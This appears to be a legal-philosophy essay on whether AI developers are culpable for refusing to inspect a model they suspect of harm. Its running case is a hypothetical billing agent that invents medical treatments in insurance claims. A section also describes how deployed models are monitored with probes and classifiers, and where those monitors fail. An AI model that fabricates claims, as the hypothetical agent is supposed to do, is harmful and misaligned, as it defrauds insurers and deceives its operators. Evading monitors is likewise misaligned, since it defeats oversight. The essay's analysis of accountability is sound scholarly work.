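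The company could also ask the practices to run an automated comparison on their own computers. A program would check whether the patient's chart records the treatment in each claim, and report only the total number of mismatches. The agent presumably already uses some of the same records to prepare claims, so the comparison would expose little more information to software.

The program would make mistakes, but the total number of flagged claims could still be informative. Suppose it detects 90% of invented treatments and wrongly flags 2% of genuine claims. With an honest agent, it would flag about 4,000 of the month's 200,000 claims. If 2,000 claims were false, it would flag 1,800 of them and about 3,960 genuine ones, for a total of about 5,760, which is far too large an increase to be due to chance.

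But the assumed false-flag rate of 2% might be wrong. A program that wrongly flagged 2.9% of genuine claims would produce about 5,800 flags even if the agent were honest. The company would first need to measure this rate on claims that the practices had already checked by hand. If the rate differed between practices or kinds of treatment, people might still need to examine a few charts.

Patients' privacy is also easier to protect in a total than in published written summaries. The program could add a small random number to the total before anyone saw it. This is the idea behind differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the published result. An error of 10 or 20 would help conceal whether a particular patient's claim was flagged, but would hardly matter beside a difference of 1,760.

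If either check is available, the memo's privacy concern is a reason not to have the company's staff read 300 charts, but not to refuse a count that reveals nothing about any patient. The concern would be a much stronger reason not to look if the practices refused to cooperate, the program proved unreliable and the company's contracts prohibited it from opening charts, though even then the company could stop filing claims.

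### How each theory judges a sincere privacy reason

Both versions of the case assume that the developer's concern for privacy is sincere. In the necessary version, opening charts is the only check that would work. In the unnecessary version, the practices are willing to do the checking themselves. None of the theorists discussed such a case, so these verdicts extend their views.

Under the unrestricted equal-culpability thesis, a good reason for not looking doesn't reduce blame. But privacy can still matter, because Sarch counts a person as wilfully ignorant only if he passed up "reasonably available steps". If the only check would break the law or a serious promise to patients, a court could decide that no reasonable step was available, and the company would be reckless but not wilfully ignorant. In the version where the refusal was unnecessary, a reasonable step was available, so the company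 would be as culpable as one that knew.

Sarch's own restricted thesis allows more variation in how serious a breach of the duty to inquire is, because the legally protected interests he considers include patients' privacy. A manager who refuses a necessary intrusion shows regard for patients while putting insurers at risk, so the breach is slight, if there is one at all. If the manager knowingly turns down the practices' offer, the refusal protects nobody and the breach is serious. It is less serious if the manager never realised that a private check was possible, because failing to think of an alternative is carelessness, not a deliberate choice to stay ignorant.

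Yaffe's model treats privacy as a cost of checking. Ignore staff costs, and suppose the company would sincerely give up $200 to avoid opening each chart. Checking a sample of 300 then has a privacy cost of $60,000, which cancels out the $60,000 expected gain from checking first. The upper limit on how much the company cares about insurers' losses therefore rises from 0.25, the limit for a company that knew, to 0.36, the limit for one that could not check.

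A greater concern for privacy would not raise the limit further, because the company could have avoided both the intrusion and the false claims by switching the agent off, and it chose to keep filing. A necessary privacy reason can therefore reduce its blame to that of an ordinary reckless company, but no lower. If the company knew that the practices would do the check without intruding on anyone's privacy, the limit goes back to 0.25.

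A sincere manager fares better under views that take motive into account. Under Husak and Callender's account or Judge Kleinfeld's motive requirement in *Heredia*, the company would not be wilfully ignorant in either version, though it could still be reckless. The *Heredia* majority would excuse it only in the necessary version, and only if a legal prohibition on opening charts left it no meaningful choice.

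Wieland's test becomes easier to apply when somebody offers a check that protects users' privacy, because the offer creates the kind of easier situation he asks us to imagine. A manager who accepts it had a motive for not looking earlier that wasn't very bad, while a continued refusal shows that privacy was not the only obstacle.

Hellman's justification account, from *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, separates the two versions most clearly, because a sincere concern for privacy does not justify an unnecessary refusal to look. Even a necessary refusal may not be justified. A confidential review of 300 charts is a real but limited intrusion, and the suspected fraud costs insurers $800,000 a month. Unless the law or a firm promise to patients prohibited the review, the company would struggle to justify refusing it. It would have a better case if confirming a minor billing error meant reading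 thousands of people's therapy conversations.

On the lesser-offence view, the result depends on how the legislature writes the offence. Husak and Callender's version has a motive condition, so it would not cover a sincere manager. A duty to take reasonable steps, without that condition, would cover a manager who turned down the practices' offer. In the necessary version, the company might have a reasonable excuse for not opening the charts but could still be guilty of a crime of recklessness for continuing to file.

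## Does saving computing and staff costs excuse a refusal to look?

Protecting privacy benefits patients, but saving money mainly benefits the company, so it looks like a weaker reason for leaving insurers at risk. It isn't always a bad reason, since no developer can afford to check everything its model does. A manager who writes "too expensive" in the memo might mean any of these things:

- The company doesn't have the money.
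- The money would do more good if the company spent it on something else.
- The company has the money and would rather keep it.

### Comparing the cost with the expected loss

Insurers' expected loss is $560,000 a month (70% of $800,000), about 37 times the $15,000 cost of the 300-chart sample. The sample has a 5% chance of missing the fraud, so the expected loss it could prevent is $532,000, still about 35 times its cost.

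If *C* is the cost of a check, *p* the suspected probability and *H* the harm, the check costs more than the expected loss when *C* > *pH*. For one month of the billing agent's work, that happens only if *p* is below 15,000/800,000, or about 2%. A manager with a 2% suspicion is not wilfully blind, even by Sarch's standard, which allows a suspicion as low as 30 or 40%. So if a suspicion is strong enough for the doctrine to apply, the cost of this check is not a good reason to refuse it.

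If *p* is 50%, a check costs more than the expected loss only if it costs more than half of the possible harm. When suspicion is high, cost is therefore a good excuse only if inspection is very expensive or the harm is small. If the suspected overcharging of insurers were only $10,000 a month and *p* were 70%, the expected loss would be $7,000 a month. A $15,000 check would not be worth buying to protect one month's claims, but it would be if the overcharging was likely to continue for three months.

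This comparison favours the company, because it counts a dollar the company saves the same as a dollar insurers lose to fraud. A court could reasonably expect a company to spend more than a dollar to avoid cheating other people out of a dollar.

### When the company can't afford to check

Sarch counts a person as wilfully ignorant only if he passed up "reasonably available steps", and a step may not be reasonably available to a company that can't pay for it. The billing company can pay the $15,000, which is 7.5% of the $200,000 it earns in fees each month.

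Even a company that was nearly bankrupt would have cheaper options. It could check 100 claims for $5,000, and there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them was false. But a small sample is less reassuring, because finding nothing wrong would lower the staff's suspicion only from 70% to about 46%. The company could also stop filing claims until it had the money.

Switching off a model can cause harm. If a hospital relied on an AI model to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations, patients might be injured without it. A developer that couldn't afford to investigate a suspected fault in that model would have a much better reason to leave it running than the billing company has.

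### When the money might do more good elsewhere

Sarch opens his book with the chief executive of a car manufacturer, CarCo, who suspects that middle managers are doctoring emissions tests. His advisers offer to run a large internal investigation, but he tells them not to bother, because the money should go towards finishing the company's fancy new headquarters. He also orders them never to raise the subject with him again, and to avoid discussing it with engineers or scientists who might know about it. The tests were fraudulent, and Sarch thinks the executive's ignorance would be no defence to a charge of aiding the fraud.

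The executive's other orders show that he wasn't only trying to save money, because asking an engineer a question costs almost nothing. But even if he had only cancelled the investigation, he would still fit Sarch's basic definition of wilful ignorance, because he had a serious suspicion and chose not to take an available step to check it. The headquarters is a poor excuse because it mostly benefits the company, while the excess emissions affect everyone else.

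The drug manufacturer in Sarch's example declines to study a risk to a few patients because the delay would deprive many others of the drug. This is a much better reason, and the decision is "nearly justified", in the phrase that Simons quotes, because investigating would mainly harm patients rather than reduce the manufacturer's profits.

Most AI developers could name a worthwhile use for the money they save. The billing company might say it needs the $15,000 to fix a fault that delays payments to doctors. The repair would have to do about $35 of good for every dollar to match the loss that the sample could prevent. The company would also have to explain why it couldn't pay for both.

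### How much does monitoring a deployed model cost?

Monitoring every interaction, rather than a sample, also adds computing costs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a second, comparably capable model to do this could double the cost of running the first. The Google DeepMind researchers studied a cheaper method that uses probes, which are small classifiers applied to the internal numbers a model already produces as it processes text. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a larger model. In a test of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

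Anthropic has reduced its costs in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first classifiers for blocking dangerous requests increased computing costs by 23.7%. Their replacement, which uses a probe to screen all traffic and more powerful classifiers to check suspicious exchanges, adds about 1%.

OpenAI has reported higher figures for more demanding checks. Safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its newer monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors. The system starts with classifiers that need little computing and passes possible problems to automated investigators, which examine a model's actions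 and any available reasoning.

The 20% figure is for OpenAI's own research and testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass this cost on to customers and did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors. In September 2026, OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers' use of its GPT-6 Astra model with outside tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" but doesn't give a figure.

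These percentages measure different things, but they give a rough idea of how much a developer could say monitoring costs. If the billing company spent $50,000 a month on running its agent, monitoring would cost $500 at Anthropic's 1%, $10,000 at OpenAI's 20%, and $50,000 if a second model of the same size checked everything. Even the last figure is less than a tenth of insurers' expected monthly loss. The monitor would need to compare each claim with the medical records the agent used to prepare it.

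### Rare harm in millions of long conversations

Cost is a more plausible excuse when the suspected harm is very rare. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million long conversations a month, and its developer thinks there is a 70% chance that it helps users commit a particular kind of fraud in one conversation per million. If it does, there are about 10 such conversations a month. A random sample of 300 would have only a 0.03% chance of including one. To have a 95% chance, staff would need to read about 2.6 million conversations, which would cost $13 million at $5 each.

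Software could do most of this reading. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists a small OpenAI safety model at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, where tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process. The model can take in about 131,000 tokens at once, so it could read a 50,000-token conversation whole.

| Step | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
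| Software reads every conversation | 500 billion tokens at $0.075 per million | $37,500 |
| It writes 500 tokens about each | 5 billion tokens at $0.30 per million | $1,500 |
| Staff review the 0.1% that it wrongly flags | 10,000 conversations at $10 each | $100,000 |
| Total | | $139,000 |

The false-flag rate and the price of staff review are assumptions, and they account for most of the total. The developer expects seven frauds a month (70% of 10), so the search costs less than the expected loss if each fraud costs its victims more than about $20,000. If the software missed half of the frauds, that threshold would be about $40,000. A developer could reasonably decide not to search if it suspected frauds of $400 each, but the expense would be a poor excuse if it suspected frauds of $100,000 each.

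The software might miss more than half of the cases it is meant to find. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs were unreliable on long ones, and that training on long inputs cost over ten times as much for similar results. New designs worked better, but the researchers still had trouble detecting users who deliberately tried to evade the probes. A developer would need to test its software on planted examples before relying on it. It could fairly refuse an expensive search that was unlikely to find anything.

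The opposite problem arises when the possible harm is very severe, because a search may be worth its cost even if the suspicion is weak. If each fraud cost $1 million, a 5% suspicion would mean an expected loss of $500,000 a month. Refusing a $139,000 search might then be reckless, but 5% is well below the "high probability" that *Global-Tech* requires. Sarch suggests that the level of suspicion needed for wilful ignorance may depend on how much harm is at stake, which would allow a lower threshold when the harm is severe.

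### How TD Bank held back its monitoring

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, limited its monitoring to control costs. Large American banks use automated rules to flag transactions that might involve money laundering, which analysts review. According to the Justice Department's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in October 2024, the bank did not substantially update its system from at least 2014 to 2022.

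The system excluded all domestic automated clearing house transactions (electronic transfers between bank accounts), most cheques and many other kinds of transaction. In a court filing, the Justice Department (2024) counted over 14.6 billion unmonitored transactions between January 2018 and April 2024, worth more than $18.3 trillion. They made up 92% of the bank's transactions by number and 74% by value. Not all of these transactions were risky, but the department's case summary, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, describes the omission as intentional.

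Executives followed what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which each department was expected to keep the same budget every year, even though the group's revenue was growing. The bank spent less on its American anti-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. In 2017 the executive who later became its chief anti-money-laundering officer put new monitoring of high-risk customers on hold, partly because of "cost". At a budget meeting in 2019, executives identified monitoring projects they could postpone and listed them as "opportunities to reduce expenses". The bank never completed two of the postponed projects.

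Some of the monitoring the bank did do was almost useless. In 2020 it added Zelle, a mobile payment service, to rules that flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But it limited customers' Zelle activity to $10,000 in any 30 days, so the rules could hardly ever flag a Zelle payment. The following year, executives told a regulator that the bank was monitoring Zelle.

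The bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to fail to maintain a proper anti-laundering programme and file accurate reports of large cash transactions. Its American parent company pleaded guilty to causing both failures. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the two companies agreed to pay a fine of about $1.43 billion, forfeit $452 million and accept an independent monitor for three years. Three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts.

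The law already required TD Bank to monitor transactions, and senior executives knew that its system was deficient, so the bank's convictions did not depend on treating a suspicion as knowledge. A developer with no such legal duty would not commit the same offence by spending too little on inspection. The bank had reasons other than cost, including its wish to offer a convenient "customer experience", and one executive blamed old technology.

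The case still helps in judging whether saving money is an excuse, because prosecutors treated the bank's budget as part of the wrongdoing. Argentieri, in *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, complained that the bank had limited its compliance spending "even while profits soared". That criticism applies only to a company that has money and prefers to keep it.

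### Allegations that OpenAI shortened its safety testing

Some plaintiffs suing OpenAI accuse it of cutting safety work short. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week to launch the model before a competing Google product. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. In 2024, before the family sued, the company said the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it had not cut corners on safety.

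These allegations are that OpenAI rushed its tests before release, not that it saved money by failing to inspect a deployed model. Delay can be expensive, so a developer in a hurry may reason in much the same way as one that wants to save money. But a developer that shortens general testing may not yet suspect any particular problem, and then it has not refused to look.

### How each theory judges a refusal to save money

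The thrifty manager who chooses not to check doesn't necessarily want to stay ignorant, and might be glad to have the results if the sample were free. Sarch notes that most courts understand deliberately preserving one's ignorance to mean acting in order to stay ignorant. Others suggest that it is enough to do something one knows will prevent one from learning the truth, and Sarch prefers this wider reading. On the narrower reading, a manager who only wanted to save $15,000, or only wanted to protect patients' privacy, might not be wilfully ignorant, even in a court that claims not to care about motive.

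On the wider reading, the unrestricted equal-culpability thesis makes the billing company as culpable as one that knew, whether it put the $15,000 towards its profits or a good cause. The only exception would be if the company could not reasonably afford any useful check, and even then it would be reckless to continue filing.

Sarch's restricted thesis also counts against the company, because the sample would have cost little compared with the harm it might have prevented. He thinks motives should not affect guilt, though they might affect the sentence. A company that saved the money for its shareholders would therefore be no guiltier than one that saved it for a new headquarters. Saving it to protect other people is different, because their interests help determine how serious the failure to inquire was, which is why the drug manufacturer's breach is slight.

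In Yaffe's model, the refusal is nearly as blameworthy as knowing, because the $15,000 cost raises the limit on *s*, the company's concern for insurers, only from 0.25 to 0.28. Now suppose the company would spend the $15,000 on either a perfect check or a project worth *G* dollars to other people, whom it cares about as much as insurers. It would turn down the check if *s*(560,000 − *G*) is less than 140,000. When *G* is $168,000, the limit on *s* reaches 0.36, the same as for a company that could not check. A more valuable project would not raise the limit further, because the company could have paid for the project and switched the agent off.

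Wieland's test depends on how much cheaper the check would have to be for the company to agree to it. The company's motive is less bad if it would have paid $10,000 than if it would have refused to pay even $100.

On Hellman's justification account, the billing company's refusal is culpable because saving $15,000 does not justify leaving insurers with an expected loss of $560,000. The same reasoning could excuse the chatbot developer that declined to spend $139,000 looking for seven frauds of $400 each. A duty to take reasonable steps, enforced through a separate offence, would probably lead to the same results. TD Bank's fine shows that penalties for inadequate monitoring need not be lenient.

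The thrifty manager would not meet Judge Kleinfeld's motive requirement in *Heredia*, since Kleinfeld regarded FedEx's wish to save time and money as innocent. Husak and Callender would not call the manager wilfully ignorant either, because their definition requires a desire to avoid blame or liability. They based it on the case of Jewell, who could easily have investigated further. His failure to do so is hard to explain unless he wanted to be able to deny knowledge. A company has to pay for every inspection, so it can refuse one to save money, without any wish to protect itself from prosecution.

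Husak and Callender could reply that a company that doesn't look in order to save money is still reckless, and that the law should punish it for recklessness. This is a reasonable answer if the only question is whether to convict the company of a crime that requires knowledge. But if no offence of recklessness covers the same conduct, the company may escape criminal punishment altogether. The offence they propose would not cover the company either, because it has the same motive condition.

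The result is also hard to accept as a judgment about blame. A company that exposes insurers to an expected loss of $560,000 to keep $15,000 shows very little concern for them, whether or not it has thought about prosecution. That counts against using Husak and Callender's test to measure a company's culpability, although the test may still identify one especially bad reason for refusing to look.

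## Does avoiding legal notice ever excuse a refusal to look?

In the third version of the billing-agent case, the manager's memo gives the reason that Husak and Callender's test picks out. If staff check 300 claims and find invented treatments, the company will have legal notice of them, so the manager would rather they didn't check. This looks like the worst of the three reasons, because it protects only the company. But the fear behind it can be realistic, since a company that finds a problem sometimes ends up in more legal trouble than one that never looked.

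### How a finding can hurt a company

Suppose staff carry out the check and find three claims for treatments that never took place. This could hurt the company in four ways:

- It may create a duty to act, such as repaying money, correcting earlier claims or reporting to a regulator.
- The results become evidence. In an American civil lawsuit, the other side can usually demand relevant internal documents and question the staff who wrote them.
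- The results help to prove causation. An insurer that sues must show that the agent caused its losses, and the company's own comparison of claims with charts would be good proof.
- They make punitive damages more likely. Courts add these to ordinary compensation to punish especially bad conduct, and a plaintiff can use the results to show that the company was aware of the danger.

Turning down the sample would not fully protect the company, because the complaints and the staff's estimate of a 70% chance of fraud already give it some notice and are themselves evidence. According to a standard summary of American tort law, which Ramakrishnan quotes, courts can award punitive damages for "reckless indifference to the rights of others". A company that keeps filing claims despite that estimate arguably shows such indifference. By refusing the sample, the manager can only keep the evidence against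 the company from getting stronger.

### The duty to return Medicare overpayments

A finding can trigger a legal duty, as it does under Medicare, the American federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Since 2010, the law has required healthcare providers to report and return an overpayment within 60 days of identifying it, and a provider that knowingly keeps the money longer can be liable under the False Claims Act. If "identifying" an overpayment meant confirming it, a provider could postpone the duty forever by never checking.

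Under the current rule, a provider can't avoid identifying an overpayment by deliberately not looking for it. Regulations in force since January 2025 say that a provider counts as having identified an overpayment when it "knowingly" receives or keeps one, which includes acting with deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, as in the False Claims Act. The previous rule also covered providers that would have found the overpayment if they had been reasonably diligent, so the change helps those that were merely careless.

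The rule also gives providers a reason to investigate. A provider that has found an overpayment can suspend the deadline for up to 180 days while it investigates in good faith whether there are related overpayments.

In the billing-agent case, this duty would fall on the doctors' practices, because they received the money. Suppose half of the agent's claims go to Medicare and it has been inventing treatments for a year. The practices would owe $400,000 for each month, or $4.8 million in total, and would probably try to recover their losses from the billing company. If they had kept the money in deliberate ignorance, the government could seek three times as much, or $14.4 million, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 per claim. Even without the per-claim penalties, not looking would save them money only if the chance of being caught was below one in three. The billing company could also be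 liable under the Act for causing the practices to submit false claims.

An early court decision on this duty, *Kane v. Healthfirst* (2015), arose after a software fault caused several New York hospitals to wrongly bill Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. An employee, Robert Kane, sent managers a list of about 900 suspect claims, roughly half of which turned out to be overpaid. His employer fired him four days later and took about two years to repay all the money. It argued that Kane's list had not identified any overpayments, because nobody had yet confirmed them. The judge refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that this interpretation would reward providers for delaying efforts to find out what they owed. The defendants settled for $2.95 million in 2016.

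A billing company that understood these rules would gain little by avoiding notice of false Medicare claims. But most of the harm an AI model might do falls outside rules like these.

### Why lawsuits can discourage investigation

The law professor Wendy Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that American courts were rewarding manufacturers for not studying their products, which made it "only rational for manufacturers to choose ignorance". A person exposed to a toxic chemical may develop cancer decades later. To sue, she needs scientific research linking the chemical to her illness, and the manufacturer is in the best position to do that research. If the manufacturer doesn't do it, probably nobody else will, and the manufacturer can generally avoid liability. If it does the research and finds a danger, it may give plaintiffs the evidence they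 need. It also can't rely on the courts to protect it for having tested its product thoroughly.

Wagner distinguished what science cannot find out from what a company could find out with a reasonable investment. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would need to compare three million exposed animals with three million unexposed ones. A manufacturer that declines to run such a study is not refusing to look. Wagner objected that courts left victims to produce the feasible research too.

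Her evidence was that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals on the market. This fits her theory but doesn't prove that manufacturers feared lawsuits, because testing also costs money and many manufacturers may never have suspected a problem.

Wagner acknowledged that her argument might not apply to harms that appear immediately or can be traced to a particular product. The argument is therefore weaker in the billing company's case. The agent's filings are on record and the charts show which treatments took place, so an insurer could prove its losses without any research by the company. The argument is stronger in the case of a chatbot that may have contributed to a suicide, because the victim's family may find it very hard to show what difference the chatbot made.

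Ramakrishnan applies a similar argument to AI developers. A developer that investigates its model can cite the investigation as evidence of reasonable care, but it creates a record that lawyers can use to show that the model causes harm and that the developer knew of the risk. He thinks the problem may be worse for AI than for most dangerous products, because regulators can require makers of cars or chemicals to test their products and disclose the results, while AI developers face no comparable rules. The problem also matters more for AI because most of the expertise needed to understand the risks of the most advanced models is inside the companies that build them.

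His argument is about incentives. He does not claim that developers care only about money, but he thinks it would be just as unwise to assume that they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

### Would strict liability solve the problem?

Under negligence law, a victim must prove that the developer was careless. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it was careful. Strict liability might therefore seem to remove the reason for staying ignorant, since the developer would have to pay regardless of what it knew.

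Ramakrishnan doubts this because evidence that the developer behaved badly would still expose it to punitive damages and could persuade jurors to award more for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish these awards, but he thinks that would have a serious drawback, because ordinary compensation alone may not make companies careful enough.

Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more dangerous to a developer, because the victim needs to prove little else to win. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model for anyone to download or keep it on its own servers, where it can log how people use it. If a criminal uses the published model for a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model was involved, so the riskier kind of release makes the developer harder to sue. Under negligence law, the developer must at least consider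 that a jury might find the decision to publish careless.

A simplified calculation shows the difference. Suppose a model causes $10 million of harm. Victims have an 80% chance of proving that the model caused it if the developer kept logs, but only 20% if it didn't. Under negligence law, they must also prove that the developer was careless. Their chance of proving this is 25% with logs and 75% without, since jurors may regard keeping no logs as careless.

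| Rule | Expected cost with logs | Expected cost without logs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 0.8 × $10 million = $8 million | 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million |
| Negligence | 0.8 × 0.25 × $10 million = $2 million | 0.2 × 0.75 × $10 million = $1.5 million |

By keeping no logs, the developer saves $6 million under strict liability but only $500,000 under negligence. With these figures, negligence law reduces the financial incentive to stay ignorant but does not remove it.

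Courts can further reduce the legal advantage of not keeping records. As Ramakrishnan notes, they often demand less proof of causation when the defendant was clearly negligent. In one of the cases he cites, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool. Nobody saw how it happened, partly because the pool had no lifeguard. The California Supreme Court therefore made the motel prove that its negligence had not caused the deaths. A court could treat a developer that should have kept logs the same way, which would make the lack of logs much less useful as a defence.

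In a later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) argues that liability rules should require companies to investigate harms they have deliberately stayed ignorant of. Ramakrishnan's proposal of extra damages for developers that don't investigate has a similar aim.

### Did Meta's lawyers restrict research on children?

In September 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that a group of current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about the company's virtual-reality research. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on the safety of children using its headsets. They said this began after another employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies in 2021, and that the aim was to let the company plausibly deny knowing about harm.

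Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Sattizahn described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn alleged that Meta then ordered the researchers to delete the recording and their written notes of what the teenager had said.

Meta denied the allegations. It said the whistleblowers had put together a few examples to fit a false story. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in the division that makes its headsets. It also said any deletion would have been to comply with privacy laws that restrict collecting data from young children without their parents' consent.

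The number of studies is good evidence that Meta did not stop researching the subject, but it doesn't show whether lawyers kept particular questions out of those studies, as the whistleblowers alleged. Meta had a plausible legal motive for doing so. Under American law, many of a general-purpose online service's duties towards children under 13 apply only if it has "actual knowledge" that a user is that young. Under that standard, unlike Medicare's rule, a company can benefit from not finding out.

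The claims are about research on people who use virtual reality, not the inspection of an AI model. If true, they show that a large technology company can restrict its own research to avoid legal notice, but they are not evidence that AI developers do so.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI is in legal trouble partly because it looked at a user's conversations. In June 2025 its automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some recommended contacting the Canadian police, but the company's leadership decided against it.

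OpenAI banned the account. It later said that it refers users to the police when there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm, and that it had not identified credible or imminent planning (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself.

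In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police and acknowledged the "harm and irreversible loss" it had suffered (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI wrote to a Canadian minister that it had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, and that it would report the account if it discovered it today.

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Thirty more people who were at the school sued in September. They allege that public relations officials overruled the safety team's recommendation to contact the police (Bond 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called this false and said public relations played no part. According to MobileSyrup, the new plaintiffs want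 punitive damages as well as compensation.

British Columbia's government filed its own lawsuit in California later that month. Its attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

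The courts do not appear to have decided whether OpenAI is liable. The company has asked for the victims' lawsuits to be dismissed, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 3 December a federal judge ordered that most of the shooter's chat logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had fought to keep the logs secret.

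These lawsuits show most of the ways a finding can hurt a company. Because employees reviewed the account, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI recognised the danger, had a duty to warn the police and deserves punishment for not doing so. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) is a partial precedent. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The duty also applies if the therapist should have reached that conclusion by professional standards, so a therapist can't escape it just by not thinking about the danger. It is uncertain whether courts will impose a similar duty on AI companies.

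Not reviewing the account would have removed only part of the case against OpenAI. The judge described ChatGPT's responses to the shooter as a central issue, and plaintiffs could have sued over those even if no employee had read them. The review also gave OpenAI a chance to prevent the shooting, and the plaintiffs' complaint is that it wasted that chance.

### The developer's best defence

A developer could argue that a finding that was ambiguous at the time will look damning after something terrible happens. Suppose its reviewers see 1,000 accounts that describe gun violence, and the owner of one later attacks people. Each account had a 0.1% chance of being the dangerous one, but jurors will hear only about that one. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, only 24% of people who judged the risk beforehand thought a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, while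 57% of those who knew that a flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not doing so.

This is a good reason to worry about unfair verdicts in cases like Tumbler Ridge. It helps the billing company much less, because a chart normally shows whether a blood test took place. If the sample revealed invented treatments and the company promptly switched off the agent, its records would show that it acted responsibly.

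The developer could also say that lawyers may properly advise clients on what records to create. Lawyers can tell staff to stick to facts, not to guess at legal conclusions and not to write "fraud" when they mean "mismatch". Lawyers can also direct an investigation so that attorney–client privilege protects many of the communications about it from disclosure.

But advice on how to record findings is different from advice not to investigate. The billing company's lawyers could supervise the review of the 300-chart sample. Privilege might then protect their discussions, but it wouldn't cover the underlying facts, and the company would still have to repay any money it owed. Because the company can investigate this way, fear of badly worded emails doesn't justify refusing to look.

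Privilege doesn't protect communications in which a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. In October 2025 a trial judge in Washington, D.C., held that this exception applied to some advice that Meta's lawyers had given about research on teenagers. The judge found that the lawyers had told researchers to block or limit parts of their findings to reduce the company's liability. Meta said that these were routine legal discussions and that it had not destroyed any findings.

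The developer's most serious argument is that the law is at fault. If two companies have equally dangerous models and the one that investigates pays more, companies will learn not to investigate. The careful company could fairly complain that it is treated worse than its rival.

That complaint doesn't excuse the rival. Suppose a bad law required landlords to repair only the gas leaks they knew about. The law would explain why a landlord who smelled gas might refuse to test for a leak, but he would still be to blame for leaving his tenants in danger. Similarly, a badly designed liability rule may explain why the billing company refused to check its agent, but it doesn't entitle the company to keep filing claims that are probably part of a fraud. If the company is afraid of what it might find, it can switch the agent off without looking.

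Avoiding legal notice can be justified when the duty it would trigger would harm other people. The defence lawyer in Hellman's example may avoid asking whether her client is lying because knowing would stop her from presenting his testimony. An AI developer might have a comparable reason not to search for users who ask about obtaining an abortion if a government required it to report every one of them. The lawyer and the developer avoid notice for someone else's sake, whereas the billing company does so to protect itself from the people its agent may be cheating.

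### How each theory judges the avoidance of notice

The unrestricted equal-culpability thesis implies that the billing company is as culpable as one that knew. Unlike the thrifty manager, a manager who wants to avoid legal notice is clearly trying not to find out.

Sarch's restricted thesis probably leads to the same result, because checking the sample takes few resources and no legally recognised interest counts against it. The privilege against self-incrimination comes closest, but American companies don't have it, and it doesn't entitle anyone to continue a suspected crime.

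In Yaffe's model, strangely, wanting to avoid legal liability can reduce the blame for refusing to check, because a company with that motive may refuse despite having more concern for insurers. Let *s* be that concern, and suppose that finding fraud would cost the company *L* dollars in liability it would otherwise escape. If the check itself is free and perfect, the company prefers not to check when 200,000 − 560,000*s* is greater than 60,000 − 0.7*L*. A company that refuses to check must therefore have *s* below 0.25 + *L*/800,000. This limit reaches 0.36 when *L* is about $86,000, which is the same limit as for a company that had no way to check, and as before it goes no higher.

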